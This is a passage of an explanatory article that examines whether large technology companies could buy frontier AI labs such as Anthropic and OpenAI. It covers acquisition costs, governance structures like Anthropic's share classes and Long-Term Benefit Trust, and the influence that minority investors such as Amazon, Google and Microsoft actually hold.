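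Share prices have moved since then, and most of these companies spent much more on data centers in 2026. But a buyer would need roughly ten times its cash, so even large changes would not let it pay in cash. OpenAI would cost slightly more at the price it was seeking.

Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind. That was about 1% of Google's cash, 0.2% of its market value and one month of its capital spending. Anthropic's price is 2,000 times as high.

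A buyer could pay in its own shares, as SpaceX did for Cursor. If Alphabet issued $1.3 trillion of new shares, Anthropic's owners would hold about a quarter of the combined company. Owners of a listed company usually expect a premium over the market price, often around 30%, which would raise the price to $1.7 trillion. Anthropic's owners would then hold about 31% of Alphabet, or half of Meta if Meta were the buyer. Such a deal would be a merger between near equals, and the buyer's shareholders would be betting much of their company on one lab's lead of a few months.

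Alphabet and Microsoft had enough money to buy the labs earlier, so price can't explain why nobody did. At the end of 2023 Alphabet had about $110 billion in cash, six times Anthropic's valuation a few weeks later. Microsoft could have paid OpenAI's early 2023 valuation more than three times over. Competition law would have been an obstacle, because British and American authorities were soon examining even the incumbents' minority investments. The founders also had little reason to sell because, unlike DeepMind's founders in 2014, they could get compute by contract.

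### Who would have to agree to a sale

A buyer with enough money would still face unusual control arrangements. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company. When OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025, someone who bought all the shares the foundation didn't hold would have owned about three-quarters of the company but couldn't have chosen any directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, also negotiated conditions for the restructuring and would probably want a say in any sale.

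In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise could trouble an incumbent that wanted to buy OpenAI to win the race. But it is a weak barrier, because OpenAI decides which projects qualify and outsiders would have great difficulty enforcing it. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing hard with Anthropic, the most obvious candidate for such help.

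Under the promise, two labs could also combine without a purchase. The assisted lab would get researchers and perhaps compute without paying OpenAI's shareholders anything. Those shareholders have invested far more than anyone had by 2018, so they would have a strong reason to object.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing, describes five classes of shares:

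| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
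| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The *Long-Term Benefit Trust* is a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They are supposed to help the company balance its profits against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In October 2026 they included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a national security think tank. Their main power is to choose directors, and they don't run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders' company can together elect the entire board.

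An incumbent that bought every Class A share on the stock market would have 49.9% of the general votes and could not elect one director against the founders' wishes. A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the incumbent would have to persuade the directors, most of whom the trust had chosen, and then the founders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests, which gives its directors another reason to refuse a high price.

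The arrangement has weak points. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders can't agree, the votes from their share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If holders of 60% of the Class A shares wanted a sale, 60% of the founders' votes would also go to the sale, and it would be approved. The founders' share also lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days. The trust has no expiration date, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

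The trust therefore protects well against a hostile bidder but much less well against founders who want to sell. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so a high price might tempt them less than it would tempt most founders. They could still accept a merger for other reasons, such as a shortage of compute or a belief that combining two labs would be safer.

Anthropic's founders and trustees are in a much stronger position than DeepMind's founders were, because they can refuse a sale, while DeepMind's founders relied on promises that Google was supposed to keep after buying the company. If they agreed to a sale, the buyer would probably insist on choosing the board, and the trust would lose its power just as a large company gained control of the technology.

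### Whether a large stake amounts to a purchase

Critics of the large technology companies argued as early as 2023 that these companies had already bought much of the leading labs at low prices. Microsoft had reportedly paid $13 billion for 49% of OpenAI. Google had paid $300 million for about 10% of Anthropic, and Amazon was investing up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The critics considered the labs legally independent but dependent in practice on their investors' computers. They argued that in a more competitive market, labs with better AI would have bought the compute they needed and overtaken the incumbents.

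The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that cloud companies are likely to profit from AI even if many labs fail. These companies earn money whenever somebody trains or uses a model, whichever lab made it. They also control many of the routes by which models reach customers, and they can afford years of losses.

These arguments are more accurate about who profits from the labs than about who makes their decisions. Microsoft's 49% entitled it to part of OpenAI's profits but not to 49% of the votes. Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon would have 23.8% if it converted all its loans to Anthropic into shares.

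| What an owner gets | Google in DeepMind | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon and Google in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the value | All | About 27% in October 2025 | 14.7% and 13.7% |
| Choice of directors | Yes | No | No |
| Use of the technology | Full ownership | A license through 2032 | They sell access to Claude |
| Power to stop sales to competitors | Yes | Not since April 2026 | No |
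| Power to redirect research | Yes | No | No |

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. The shares gain votes if either company sells them to an unrelated buyer, but Amazon can never vote its own. Fortune reports that Google also agreed to own no more than 15% of the company, which prevents a gradual takeover. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2024 that Google's investment had not given it material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, the same authority found that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI.

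Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic have been very profitable. Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 on terms that let it take shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. At $97 a share, each dollar lent became worth about $46 or $19. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the two companies' stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price, including about $260 billion in paper profit. If Anthropic builds AGI and makes enormous profits from it, Amazon and Google will receive a large part of those profits.

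A minority stake can therefore protect a company that mainly fears being left poorer by somebody else's AGI. It is much less useful to a company that wants to decide how AGI is used, keep it from competitors or build the next version. Amazon and Google are competitors, and neither can shut the other out of Anthropic, which Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in. In the November share sale, Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting stock, out of $26 billion that went to chip and cloud companies.

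The critics' point about computers is stronger. A supplier that provides much of a lab's compute, and sells the lab's models to many of the lab's customers, could seriously damage the lab even without voting rights. Microsoft used that kind of pressure, along with its contractual rights, when OpenAI wanted to restructure. But a lab with several suppliers can shift work between them, and Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would also lose one of the largest customers in the industry. An incumbent can use this kind of dependence to demand better terms, or perhaps to block a particular plan, but not to run the lab.

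The prediction that dependent labs could not pull ahead has also failed so far. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored above every model their investors had made. Those investors are still building their own AI, as if they had not bought AGI. Google owns nearly a seventh of Anthropic and keeps developing Gemini. Amazon has invested in both labs and still trains its Nova models, and Microsoft started a superintelligence team within days of securing its 27% stake in OpenAI.
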